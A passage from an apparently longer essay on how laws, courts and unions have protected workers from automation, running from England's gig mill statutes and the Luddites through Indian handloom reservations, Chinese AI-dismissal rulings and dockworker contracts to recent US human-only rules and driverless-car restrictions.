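English guilds had mostly decayed by 1650, but some old statutes still favoured cloth workers. In 1552 Parliament had banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth before shearing. An Act of 1555 limited the number of looms that a clothier outside the towns could own, and the Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship. Nobody had repealed these laws, though for long periods hardly anybody enforced them.

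Around 1800, employers were installing gig mills and shearing frames, which threatened the croppers, skilled men who trimmed cloth with heavy hand shears. The croppers hired lawyers and demanded that the courts apply the statutes. Employers replied that the old laws would make much of the modern industry illegal. Parliament suspended the statutes for the woollen trade in 1803, renewed the suspension every year, and repealed them in 1809. The repeal ended a ban on gig mills that had been on the books for more than 250 years, less than a decade after serious efforts to enforce it began.

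The Luddite attacks followed, beginning in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. They were carried out in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who supposedly smashed two stocking frames in a temper in about 1779 but probably never existed. Most of the machines that the Midlands knitters broke were stocking frames, which had been invented more than two hundred years earlier. The knitters objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, badly finished stockings, hired untrained workers and cut pay. They also sought a law to regulate their trade. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. The popular image of Luddites as enemies of new technology fits the Yorkshire croppers better, since they attacked shearing frames and gig mills.

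The government responded with force. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the army sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

The croppers failed to stop the machines from spreading. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson quotes figures showing that Yorkshire's gig mills increased from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and its machine-driven shears from about 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work, though a post-war slump accounts for some of that unemployment.

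Resistance did delay machines in some places. Workers in the West of England fought both the gig mill and the scribbling machine, which prepared wool for spinning. According to research cited by Desmet and Parente, this was a major reason why the region lost its lead in woollen cloth to the West Riding of Yorkshire. Opposition to the scribbling machine ended in 1795, after a trade boom. In 1831, during a dispute over prices, rioters in Coventry burned down a small factory that was testing steam-powered ribbon looms, and its backers abandoned the scheme. This kept the machine out of Coventry for a few years, while other towns built up the business. By 1838 Congleton, Leek and Derby had 587 power looms between them.

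### Threshing machines

Threshing, or beating grain out of harvested crops, gave farm labourers much of their winter work until farmers began to use machines. From 1830 to 1832, labourers across England smashed threshing machines, burned barns and demanded higher wages in what became known as the Captain Swing riots. "Captain Swing", whose name appeared on many of the threatening letters, was a fictional figure like Ned Ludd.

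Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales, which listed the equipment, to identify parishes where farmers had adopted the machines, and matched those parishes to records of some 3,000 incidents. About a quarter of parishes with an advertised machine had a riot, compared with about one in seven of the others.

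That comparison alone could mislead, since farmers might have bought machines in places that were already poor or tense. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict which ones would adopt the machine. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop that early machines threshed best. Parishes with more heavy soil were likelier to adopt the machine, and they did have more riots. The method works only if heavy soil didn't lead to unrest in some other way, an assumption that is plausible but can't be proved. The advertisements also leave out machines on farms that were never put up for sale.

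The effect was weaker where labourers could get other work, and stronger where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poorer. How people reacted to displacement evidently depended heavily on what else they could do.

The courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But the rioters probably achieved more than the Luddites. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not soon return on their former scale. Farmers had good reason to hesitate, because the machines saved them only a modest amount while labour was cheap, and using one put their barns at risk of arson. In the notation above, the rioters raised the cost of getting past the workers while $G$ was still small.

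### India's handlooms

In a modern case, India's government took the workers' side, at least officially. The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act 1985 let the central government reserve types of cloth for handlooms, and a 1986 order reserved 22, including certain saris, towels and bedsheets. A power loom owner who made them could go to prison for six months or pay a fine of up to 5,000 rupees per loom, though inflation soon reduced the fine's real value. The law was very close to a human-only rule, except that it reserved the work for people using a particular tool.

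Power loom owners challenged the ban in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold it until 1993. In 1996 the government cut the list of articles reserved for handlooms to 11. Officials had defined these articles by fibre and design, so a manufacturer could sometimes escape the ban by changing the cloth slightly. Others copied handloom saris and sold the copies as handloom-made. Inspectors generally had to find a power loom while it was weaving a reserved article, in a trade made up of huge numbers of small workshops.

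Official censuses counted about 6.5 million handloom workers in 1995–96, 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20. The Act may have slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and nobody knows how many workers there would have been without it. The millions of people it was supposed to help also remained poor, since a reserved market does little for wages when cheap copies set the price.

### India's reservation for small firms

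The second Indian system protected small firms. From 1967 the government reserved certain products for small manufacturers, starting with 47 and eventually covering more than 800, from pickles to many kinds of clothing. It defined "small" by the value of a factory's plant and machinery, which could not exceed 10 million rupees for much of the period around 2000. The government wanted to create jobs, on the theory that small firms use more labour per rupee invested. Larger firms already making a reserved product could continue with capped output, and other larger firms could enter if they exported most of what they made.

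This restriction lasted longer than most of the machine bans, partly because an official can check a factory's size more easily than the origin of a sari, and because India restricted imports. Once India opened its markets in the 1990s and early 2000s, foreign factories of any size could sell goods there that large Indian factories were not allowed to make. The government began removing products from the list in 1997 and removed the last 20 in 2015.

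India removed its product reservations for small firms in stages, so *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) could compare factories whose products lost their reservation early with those whose products lost it later. It also compared districts by how much of their employment had been in products that later lost their reservation. The small firms that had been protected shrank, but factories that moved into the newly opened products grew by more. Employment and wages rose faster in the districts most exposed to the change, so the policy, which was meant to create jobs, had apparently slowed job growth.

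García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas (2014), in *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors*, estimated the cost with a model in which more talented managers run larger firms. The reservations stopped some of those managers from expanding and kept others from making the protected products. In the model, abolishing the rules would have raised output per worker across the economy by about 3%. The loss was noticeable but not ruinous, considering how many products the system covered.

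The employment result is more awkward for defenders of protection, but it depends on the large factories having used their freedom to hire people. A large factory in 2005 used more machinery per worker than a small one, but it could sell so much more that total employment rose.

### How far this applies to AI

An AI system that does the whole job gives its owner no such reason to hire. Earlier machines replaced some tasks and left others to people. Somebody had to tend the ribbon loom, and Prussia's guild masters could install one and stay in business. Saxony's payments helped weavers make the switch. If AI can also do the tending, the growth that absorbed displaced workers in the past could happen without creating jobs for them. In that case, Martin, Nataraj and Harrison's result would be a poor guide to what happens when a government lifts a human-only rule.

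The threshing riots suggest that workers would also resist harder, because other work nearby softened the effect of the machine. But they wouldn't necessarily win. The croppers were desperate, but few of them could vote, and Parliament removed their legal protection in less than ten years. Guild masters were a small, well-connected minority, and they kept their privileges for centuries. Campanella (2023) considers the guilds a better parallel for AI than the Luddites. That seems right for doctors, lawyers and teachers, who have licences and professional bodies experienced in dealing with legislatures, but it is less convincing for call-centre workers.

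Displacement across most occupations would make $L$ enormous. It would also change $G$, because a country can enrich itself by taking customers from its neighbours, but the world as a whole can't. AI could still make the world rich enough to compensate everyone, since it would produce far more than people do now. But the winners in these cases seldom chose to compensate the losers. Basel's merchants paid the council, and the army protected English mill owners. Employers who paid for their workers' consent, as some did in later dock and railway agreements, usually faced unions that could stop the work.

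The old cases are most useful for judging which jobs a government can protect. Ribbons are light, durable and easy to smuggle, and translations and software cross borders even more easily. A government can keep out a technology if rivals can't bring in its products. Japan, for example, restricted firearms for a long time while no foreign army threatened it. Guilds also found it easier to protect trades that served local customers. In the Flemish town of Oudenaarde in 1541, according to Desmet and Parente, bakers, tailors and shoemakers worked under strict rules with one or two apprentices each, while masters in tapestry-making, an export trade, employed around thirty people. Primary school teachers are in much the same position as the bakers, provided that parents can't turn to an unregulated school.

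## What do dismissal rules and union contracts protect?

A government or union that can't keep a machine out of a trade may still be able to protect the people who already work in it. Most dismissal rules and union contracts do this. Workers keep their jobs until they leave, or the employer pays them to go. Either way, the employer doesn't have to replace them.

The slower method is attrition, which means not replacing workers who retire or resign. If a company with 1,000 clerks promises never to dismiss them but stops hiring, and 5% leave each year, about 600 remain after ten years and 360 after twenty. The current clerks lose nothing, but people who would have applied later lose the chance of a clerk's job there.

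A buyout is quicker. Replacing one of the town's $60-an-hour tutors with the $10 AI would save a school $50 an hour. A tutor whose time is worth $40 an hour elsewhere would lose only $20, so any payment between $20 and $50 for each lost hour leaves both sides better off. If the tutor's time is worth only $10 elsewhere, the tutor needs the full $50 and the school gains nothing. Buyouts are therefore easiest to agree on while workers can take another job or retire, and they become harder as AI takes over the other jobs.

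The price also depends on what the employer can do without the worker's consent. A school that is free to dismiss the tutor has no financial reason to pay even $20.

### The Hangzhou ruling

Chinese employers have no such freedom. In November 2022 a man identified only as Zhou became a quality supervisor at a technology company in Hangzhou, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He checked the output of AI language models until the company decided that AI could do the checking. It offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it ended his contract, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. The company said the reason was a reorganisation. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that Zhou learned only during arbitration that the reason was AI.

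China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a blameless worker on a few grounds. One is that the contract can no longer be performed because of a "major change in the objective circumstances" behind it. The usual examples are a merger or a move to another city. Before dismissing a worker on this ground, the employer must try to agree on new terms.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held in April 2026 that replacing Zhou with AI did not qualify. The company had chosen AI because it was cheaper, and had not shown that the contract had become impossible to perform. The court also found that offering Zhou other work at a 40% pay cut was not reasonable.

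According to 新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026), the court awarded Zhou 261,695 yuan, which is about ten and a half months of his old salary. He probably received more than that in total, because the company had already offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, and Information Age's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* describes the award as extra compensation.

A lawful dismissal for a major change costs the employer severance pay, based on length of service, plus a month's salary if it gives no notice. An unlawful dismissal costs double the severance. If the company's offer included one month's salary of 25,000 yuan, the severance was 286,695 yuan. Doubling that and subtracting the original offer gives

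$$2 \times 286{,}695 - 311{,}695 = 261{,}695,$$

which is exactly what the court awarded. On this reading, removing Zhou cost the company 573,390 yuan, or about 23 months of his salary.

The ruling therefore makes companies pay for replacing a worker but doesn't stop them from doing it. Zhou was 35, and employing him at the same salary until he was 60 would have cost 7.5 million yuan. If the AI system costs little to run, the company recovers the whole payment in about two years. Chinese law also lets unlawfully dismissed workers ask for their jobs back if the contract can still be performed, which would be much stronger protection, but Zhou asked for money instead.

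### A designer in Guangzhou

The courts in Guangzhou reached the same result for a graphic designer named Wei, whose company had abolished his post after introducing an AI drawing system. The company had paid him about 41,000 yuan, and the courts ordered it to pay another 35,000. Arbitrators had rejected his claim before the case reached the courts, according to 中国网's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026).

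The company still employed designers to handle whole projects, a job Wei said he would have accepted, and this weakened the company's case. It had also offered him no training and could not prove that it had discussed anything with him except the terms of his departure.

The judge, Chen Shiyuan, didn't rule out AI as a lawful reason for dismissal. In 工人日报's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗* (2026), she explained that a court must ask whether replacement in that industry and job had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The old job must also have permanently disappeared, with no realistic prospect of retraining or reassigning the worker.

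Better AI would make some of this easier for employers to prove. If every competitor has automated a job, a company can plausibly say that it had no choice but to do the same, and it may have no other human work to offer. But it will struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee AI's effects. The protection the test gives in 2030 may depend on which of these points courts take more seriously.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* that the Hangzhou court called its judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later rulings. Such cases don't bind other Chinese courts the way a Supreme Court decision binds American ones, so those courts have some room to decide. An arbitration panel in Beijing had already taken a similar view in a case that the city published in December 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the worker in that case had collected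 map data by hand since 2009, before the employer switched to automated collection.

### Job losses without dismissals

These rulings apply only when an employer dismisses somebody and the real reason becomes known. 虎嗅网's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a legal commentary, gives the example of a team of ten whose work three people can do with AI. The job still exists, so the company can remove the other seven one at a time, citing poor performance or a reorganisation. If it follows the correct procedure each time, a court will have trouble finding anything unlawful, so an employer that admits to replacing people with AI is more likely to lose in court than one that hides it.

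Employers can also avoid dismissals altogether. 虎嗅网's commentary *观察｜AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (2026) describes managers who leave a vacancy open for three months while the remaining staff cover the work with AI, then cut the post if nothing goes wrong. A personnel manager at one internet company said their department had lost three posts this way in 2026. Contractors are even easier to remove. In Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), a contractor in Hangzhou said that a large internet firm had begun quietly dropping contractors in March and was also hiring fewer graduates.

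Dismissal law may encourage this, since an employer who expects to pay two years' salary to remove someone will be more cautious about hiring. But it can't be the whole explanation, because American employers have also hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and American law generally lets them dismiss staff far more cheaply.

There are few court cases in any event. *从“人机之争”到“人机协作* (张, 沈 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhejiang Daily reporters found 12 disputes over AI replacement in China's database of judgments. The true number is higher, because the database is incomplete and many disputes end in arbitration, but demand for staff has fallen on a much larger scale. The same investigation cites recruitment data from 300 cities, where demand for sales, administrative, finance and legal staff fell by between 10% and 30% in the first eight months of 2025. A weak economy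 probably accounts for some of that fall.

Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, doubts that the government has the capacity or interest to enforce its employment laws rigorously. He said in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that a country can't set out to dominate AI and then be shocked when companies use it to replace workers. Zhou had not found a suitable job by October 2026, more than a year and a half after his dismissal.

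China's central government has begun to address AI's effect on jobs as well as dismissals. In guidelines published that month, its State Council called for a system to assess the employment risks of adopting AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). It also asked officials to manage the pace of AI adoption in industries that employ many people, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Under the guidelines, companies should consider giving affected staff advance warning and help moving to other work. The guidelines are not compulsory and set no penalties.

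Retraining may not lead to jobs for many people either. The retailer JD.com plans to train 700,000 manual workers to maintain and repair robots, but 虎嗅网 estimates that the company is likely to have only around 10,000 such jobs.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Unions can win much longer protection than courts usually give. On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the boiler supplied with fuel and water. Diesel locomotives have no such boiler, but in 1937 the American firemen's union persuaded the railways to keep a fireman on most of them. It argued that a second person in the cab could watch the track and take over if the driver fell ill.

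By the late 1950s the railways were campaigning against "featherbedding", their term for paying people for work nobody needed. A presidential commission sided with them in 1962 and recommended removing firemen from freight and yard locomotives. The unions threatened a national strike. In August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, which it had never done before in peacetime.

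The arbitrators let the railways eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, but how well a fireman was protected depended on his length of service. Those with at least ten years could generally stay until they retired or moved on. Those with two to ten years could keep working unless the railway offered them a comparable job. The newest could be dismissed with severance pay. Roughly 18,000 jobs disappeared in about two years.

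The arbitrators' award expired in 1966, and the unions tried to win the jobs back. A settlement in 1972 let the railways phase out the remaining posts by attrition, while keeping some firemen as trainee drivers. The 1937 agreement had delayed the end of the job by a generation, and many of the men it covered finished their careers on the railway.

American firemen's bargaining power came from the railway unions' ability to stop the trains, which no American government could tolerate for long, rather than from the value of a fireman's work on a diesel. Canadian firemen lacked that power. When they struck against the Canadian Pacific Railway in May 1958 to keep their places on diesels, other railway workers kept the trains running, and the strike collapsed within days.

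### How dockworkers sold their work rules

Dockworkers on the American West Coast negotiated before machines had taken most of their work. For decades their union had enforced rules that limited the weight of each load, set the number of people in each gang, and required some cargo to be handled twice. Harry Bridges, the union's president, concluded that the union couldn't defend these rules forever and should sell them while they were still worth something.

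Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers gained broad freedom to bring in machines and drop the old rules. In return, they paid about $5 million a year into a fund for the workers, a total of $29 million by 1966. The agreement protected fully registered dockworkers from layoffs caused by machines and guaranteed them a minimum weekly income if mechanisation cut their hours. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or leave at 62 and receive the same total at $220 a month over three years.

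By most estimates, the employers saved several times what they paid. Cargo volume grew so fast that the income guarantee was hardly needed, and most of the older men did well. The agreement offered much less to partly registered and casual workers, who had no claim on the fund.

It also barely covered work that left the docks. Shipping containers allowed other workers to pack cargo in warehouses far inland, and this was one of the main grievances when the West Coast dockworkers struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. Their union later accepted more automation in its 2008 contract, which let employers install robotic equipment. Several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have done so.

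The East Coast union took a harder line. From the 1960s it won New York dockworkers a guaranteed annual income, which paid them for a set number of hours a year even when there were no ships to unload. Employers spent decades buying out the workers who held that right.

In October 2024 the same union closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Its current contract raises basic pay from $39 an hour to $63 over six years and bans machines that work without any human involvement. Employers can still introduce partly automated cranes if they meet agreed staffing terms, which reportedly include one additional union worker for each new crane.

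The contract therefore comes closer to a human-only rule than the 1960 agreement did, but it expires on 30 September 2030. If automated ports elsewhere are much cheaper by then, employers will gain more from ending the ban and have more reason to sit through a long strike. The union would have to win the ban again, but not the pensions that dockworkers have already earned. Unions can also ask legislators for a rule that outlasts the contract, though California's governor vetoed a bill on port automation.

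### Writers and actors

Hollywood's unions were among the first to strike partly over generative AI. Screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118.

The writers' contract did not recognize AI as an author. A studio could give a writer an AI-generated draft, but it had to disclose that AI had generated the draft and could not use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. It also could not require a writer to use AI. These terms removed much of the financial reason for generating a rough script with AI and paying a writer less to fix it. The contract also required many television series to hire a minimum number of writers, starting at three for the shortest seasons. Shows whose creator wrote every episode were exempt.

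The actors' union contract protected actors much better against digital copies of themselves than against invented performers. A studio that made a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of a real person's face, body or voice) during a production needed the actor's consent to use it, and generally had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. A studio that wanted an entirely synthetic performer, resembling no identifiable actor, had to notify the union and bargain over it, but the union could not veto it.

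The writers' contract expired on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June, so each union had to bargain over AI again when the technology was far better than in 2023.

### What happens when AI can replace the strikers?

Each of these unions could stop valuable work that employers couldn't quickly find other people to do. A ship costs money every day it waits outside a port, and replacement crane drivers need training. The savings from new machines were also large enough to pay for the workers' consent.

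A strike that costs a studio $1 million a day in lost output would cost only $200,000 a day if AI could keep 80% of the output going. The strikers would lose as much pay as before, but the studio could hold out five times as long for the same loss. American law already lets most private employers permanently replace people who strike over pay, but employers have had to find and train the replacements. AI could make the threat of permanent replacement credible in jobs where it mostly wasn't before.

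The calculation changes if the last 20% of the work is essential to the rest. A port with automatic cranes can't load a ship safely unless someone fastens the containers. The few people who do that job could have as much power as the whole workforce once had. They would have little need to share it with colleagues who have already gone, and the employer would have a strong reason to automate their job next.

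Some contracts are meant to keep strikes effective. The video game agreement that American performers ratified in 2025 lets them suspend consent for new material from their digital replicas during a strike. This prevents a company from using a striking actor's voice to break the strike, but not from using a synthetic voice modeled on no particular person.

The third source of leverage may last longer, because AI that does a job for a small fraction of a salary leaves the employer with large savings to share. But an employer can't keep those savings if its rivals adopt the same AI and cut their prices. The West Coast shipping companies avoided this problem by negotiating as one association, so none could undercut the others by refusing to pay into the fund. A software company whose customers can switch to a rival abroad would find it much harder to finance a similar deal.

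Unions that expect to lose their power to strike therefore do better to bargain early, as Bridges did, and to ask for things they won't have to win again, such as money paid into a pension fund now, which is safer than a promise to keep hiring. Zhou didn't need the power to strike, because a court could order his employer to pay even though AI had made him replaceable. Legal protection like his lasts only as long as the state is willing to enforce it.

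## Which work does the law now reserve for people?

Zhou's employer had to pay to dismiss him, but was then free to leave his work to AI. A human-only rule is meant to stop employers from doing that. By late 2026 several American states had such rules, mostly in teaching and health care. Most of these rules reserve less work for people than their supporters suggested when announcing them.

### Teaching posts

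California's "natural person" rule for public school employees and contractors covers jobs from teacher and principal to nurse and psychologist, according to GovBuddy's copy of the text. The law includes no penalty and no designated enforcer, so if a district gave one of these jobs to software, a teachers' union would probably have to ask a court to enforce the rule. A company isn't a natural person either, so a literal reading would also exclude companies, which legislators can hardly have intended.

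A second law, signed on 27 August 2026, covers California State University and its 22 campuses. According to GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), the instructor of record, who is officially responsible for a course, must be a person who meets the trustees' rules for teaching staff. The same requirement applies to every professor, lecturer, librarian, counsellor and coach. Employees may still use AI tools in their work. Again, there is no penalty or named enforcer. Similar laws for the state's community colleges date from 2024 and 2025.

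The law does not affect the purchase that prompted it. Senator Sabrina Cervantes, the law's author, complained that the university had signed a $17 million contract for ChatGPT without the consent of its teaching staff. The university has since extended that contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026). It can still buy AI that does part of the teaching, as long as a qualified person is responsible for the course.

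Illinois goes slightly further, because its rule covers the teaching itself as well as the post. A 2025 law requires a qualified person to teach each community college course and forbids colleges to use AI as the sole source of instruction in that person's place. Instructors may use AI to supplement their teaching, and since the law bans AI only as the "sole" source, colleges could still use it for much of the instruction.

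### Clinical decisions and therapy

California's clinical law, signed on 30 September 2026, reserves tasks for people, rather than whole jobs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence. They also may not use it to direct unlicensed staff in such work, so they cannot save money by having an untrained assistant follow instructions from a screen. When AI output informs a patient's care, the employer must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgment.

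The law reserves tasks that require a licence under existing licensing law, rather than listing them itself, so if legislators later decide that a procedure no longer needs a licence, AI may do it too. The law exempts appointment reminders, record updates and other messages that involve no professional judgment, as well as AI that trainees use on a supervised course. Medical boards can discipline doctors who break the rules, and a licensing board can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

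The ban applies only to health care providers' own use of AI. It does not cover someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain, and the only new duty for companies that offer health chatbots is to keep medical information confidential.

Illinois has a more detailed rule on therapy. Since August 2025, only licensed professionals may offer therapy there, whether in person or through AI. They can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session with it. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy are exempt. The state's professional regulator enforces the law, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according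 to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025).

A 2025 Nevada Act bars public schools from using AI to do the work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker that concerns pupils' mental health. The Act allows fines of up to $15,000 for companies that present their AI as able to provide professional mental health care, but it sets no fine for schools that break the rule. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a 2026 Rhode Island law that forbids replacing therapeutic functions with AI but allows AI to support the delivery of care.

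Some health laws reserve much less than a whole job for people. According to Khan and Bernhardt (2025), in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, Oregon and California forbid companies to advertise a chatbot as a licensed nurse. These bans protect the nurse's title more than the nurse's work. Under a 2024 California law, an insurer's software may approve a treatment, but only a licensed professional may refuse it on medical grounds.

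### Checkouts in Long Beach

A 2025 ordinance in Long Beach, California, requires large grocery shops and pharmacies to have one worker for every three self-checkout machines and to keep at least one ordinary checkout open while the machines are running. A shop with six machines therefore needs at least three people on the checkouts. Customers with more than 15 items have to use a cashier. The East Coast dockworkers' contract similarly ties staffing to new cranes.

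Unlike the teaching laws, the ordinance raised private firms' costs as soon as it took effect. Some Vons and Albertsons shops in the city responded by closing their self-checkouts. That may have helped cashiers even more than the ratio did, though customers buying only a few items probably disliked the long queues.

### Why some bills became law

The state university law required nobody to give up much. It passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 74–0, and the committee that examined it had no opposition on file and expected no effect on the state's budget. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* notes few examples of the university trying to replace its teaching staff with AI. The state was also setting terms for its own employees, so no private company stood to lose business.

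Bills that would have changed what employers were already doing met more resistance, and legislators narrowed several of them. The school bill began with broad limits on education technology, including a ban on forcing staff to use it, but legislators dropped these limits over concerns about how they would work in practice, EdSource reported. The clinical bill originally banned AI "replacement" of professionals. By April 2026 it instead required health facilities to ensure that "no clinical decision is based solely on" AI output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The final law requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed associations of doctors and hospitals, the state Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet among the bill's opponents.

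Two other health bills reached Governor Newsom in September 2026, and he vetoed both. One would have let health workers override AI recommendations without punishment. The California Hospital Association and its allies argued that letting staff do this unsupervised could harm patients. Newsom's narrower objection was that he didn't want the state's Labor Commissioner ruling on clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

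The other bill would have banned AI therapy on terms close to those in force in Illinois. It concerned a licensed profession with vulnerable clients, and LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows that it passed 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly. Despite the clients' vulnerability and the almost unanimous votes, Newsom vetoed it as too broad, partly because it would have required professionals to approve the results of routine screening.

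Transport bills have done worst. Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, arguing that state regulators already had the power to keep the trucks safe. Bloomberg Government reported that in 2025 the governors of California and Colorado vetoed bills to require human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, and that California's governor also vetoed a bill to discourage automation of dock work. These bills would have denied organised companies a large saving that they were already spending money to obtain.

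But Newsom also signed a bill that imposes a cost on many private firms, so cost to business isn't an absolute barrier. The bill requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes, but only when a customer asks for one, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

Politics also mattered. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for his expected presidential campaign, and that he signed seven of them. One of the seven, SB 947, limits the use of AI in firing decisions and revises a bill he had vetoed the year before. One governor made so many of these decisions that they are a poor guide to what other states will do. The most plausible pattern is that human-only rules pass easily while nobody is yet saving much money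 by using AI in the jobs they cover. Legislators who wait until the savings are obvious will probably face a much stronger lobby.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Technology companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with a weaker national standard, or with none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Trump administration then threatened to cut funding for states whose AI rules might hold back innovation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

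An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The rules on teachers and therapists would also be awkward to challenge, because states have long decided whom their own schools employ and who may practise medicine.

Rules requiring human truck drivers are more open to legal challenge. A 1994 federal law stops states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, but lets them regulate vehicle safety. A state that required a driver in every freight truck, and openly did so to save jobs, would invite a lawsuit it could easily lose. Supporters of such a rule therefore have a legal reason to argue for it on safety grounds, even if they mainly care about jobs. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict states further by letting driverless trucks cross state lines even where state law requires a driver.

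### Driverless taxis and trucks

Driving is a good test of how long a safety argument can protect a job, because driverless cars have a measurable safety record. Waymo, the largest American operator, carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas. A city can also enforce a ban on driverless taxis fairly easily, because taxi rides can't be supplied from abroad.

In September 2026, Minneapolis council members proposed requiring every driverless car to carry a human "safety monitor" paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They cited safety and the likely loss of work for Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Hughes considered jobs the bigger motive (*Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, 2026). Mayor Jacob Frey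 vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override the veto in October (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

At the city's minimum wage of about $16 an hour, a monitor would have added about $8 to the cost of each trip if the car completed two trips an hour. That is nearly half of the $17.25 median Waymo fare that Obi found. The benefit to riders is less clear, because a monitor helps only while paying attention. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person in the driver's seat had been watching a television programme on a phone.

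Safety figures also increasingly favor driverless cars. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported that November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. By that estimate, human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury crashes over the same miles.

Waymo produced that comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The analysis is also much more informative about city streets than about freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025.

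A year later, California banned Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California in 2026.

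The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. A car can be much safer than a person on average and still have a dangerous weakness around roadworks, and injury counts leave out near misses. But the ban gives human drivers little lasting protection. It applies only to freeways, and driverless cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. It also concerns a specific fault, so the reason for it disappears if Waymo fixes that fault.

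Unions have done better where driverless taxis were not yet legal. New York's traffic law is written for human drivers. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

After meeting labour leaders, including some from a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have let companies like Waymo into the state, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. Boston councillors had already proposed a local rule in 2025 requiring a human safety operator in each autonomous vehicle. Petersen (2026) reported in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* that in October 2026 drivers' unions warned a city committee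 in neighbouring Cambridge about the effects of driverless cars on safety and drivers' incomes.

The existing law in each place probably explains these results better than the safety record does, since Waymo's cars are presumably no more dangerous in Boston than in Los Angeles. Drivers in New York and Massachusetts only had to stop a change in the law, while the drivers' allies in California and Minneapolis needed a new rule and the signature of a governor or mayor.

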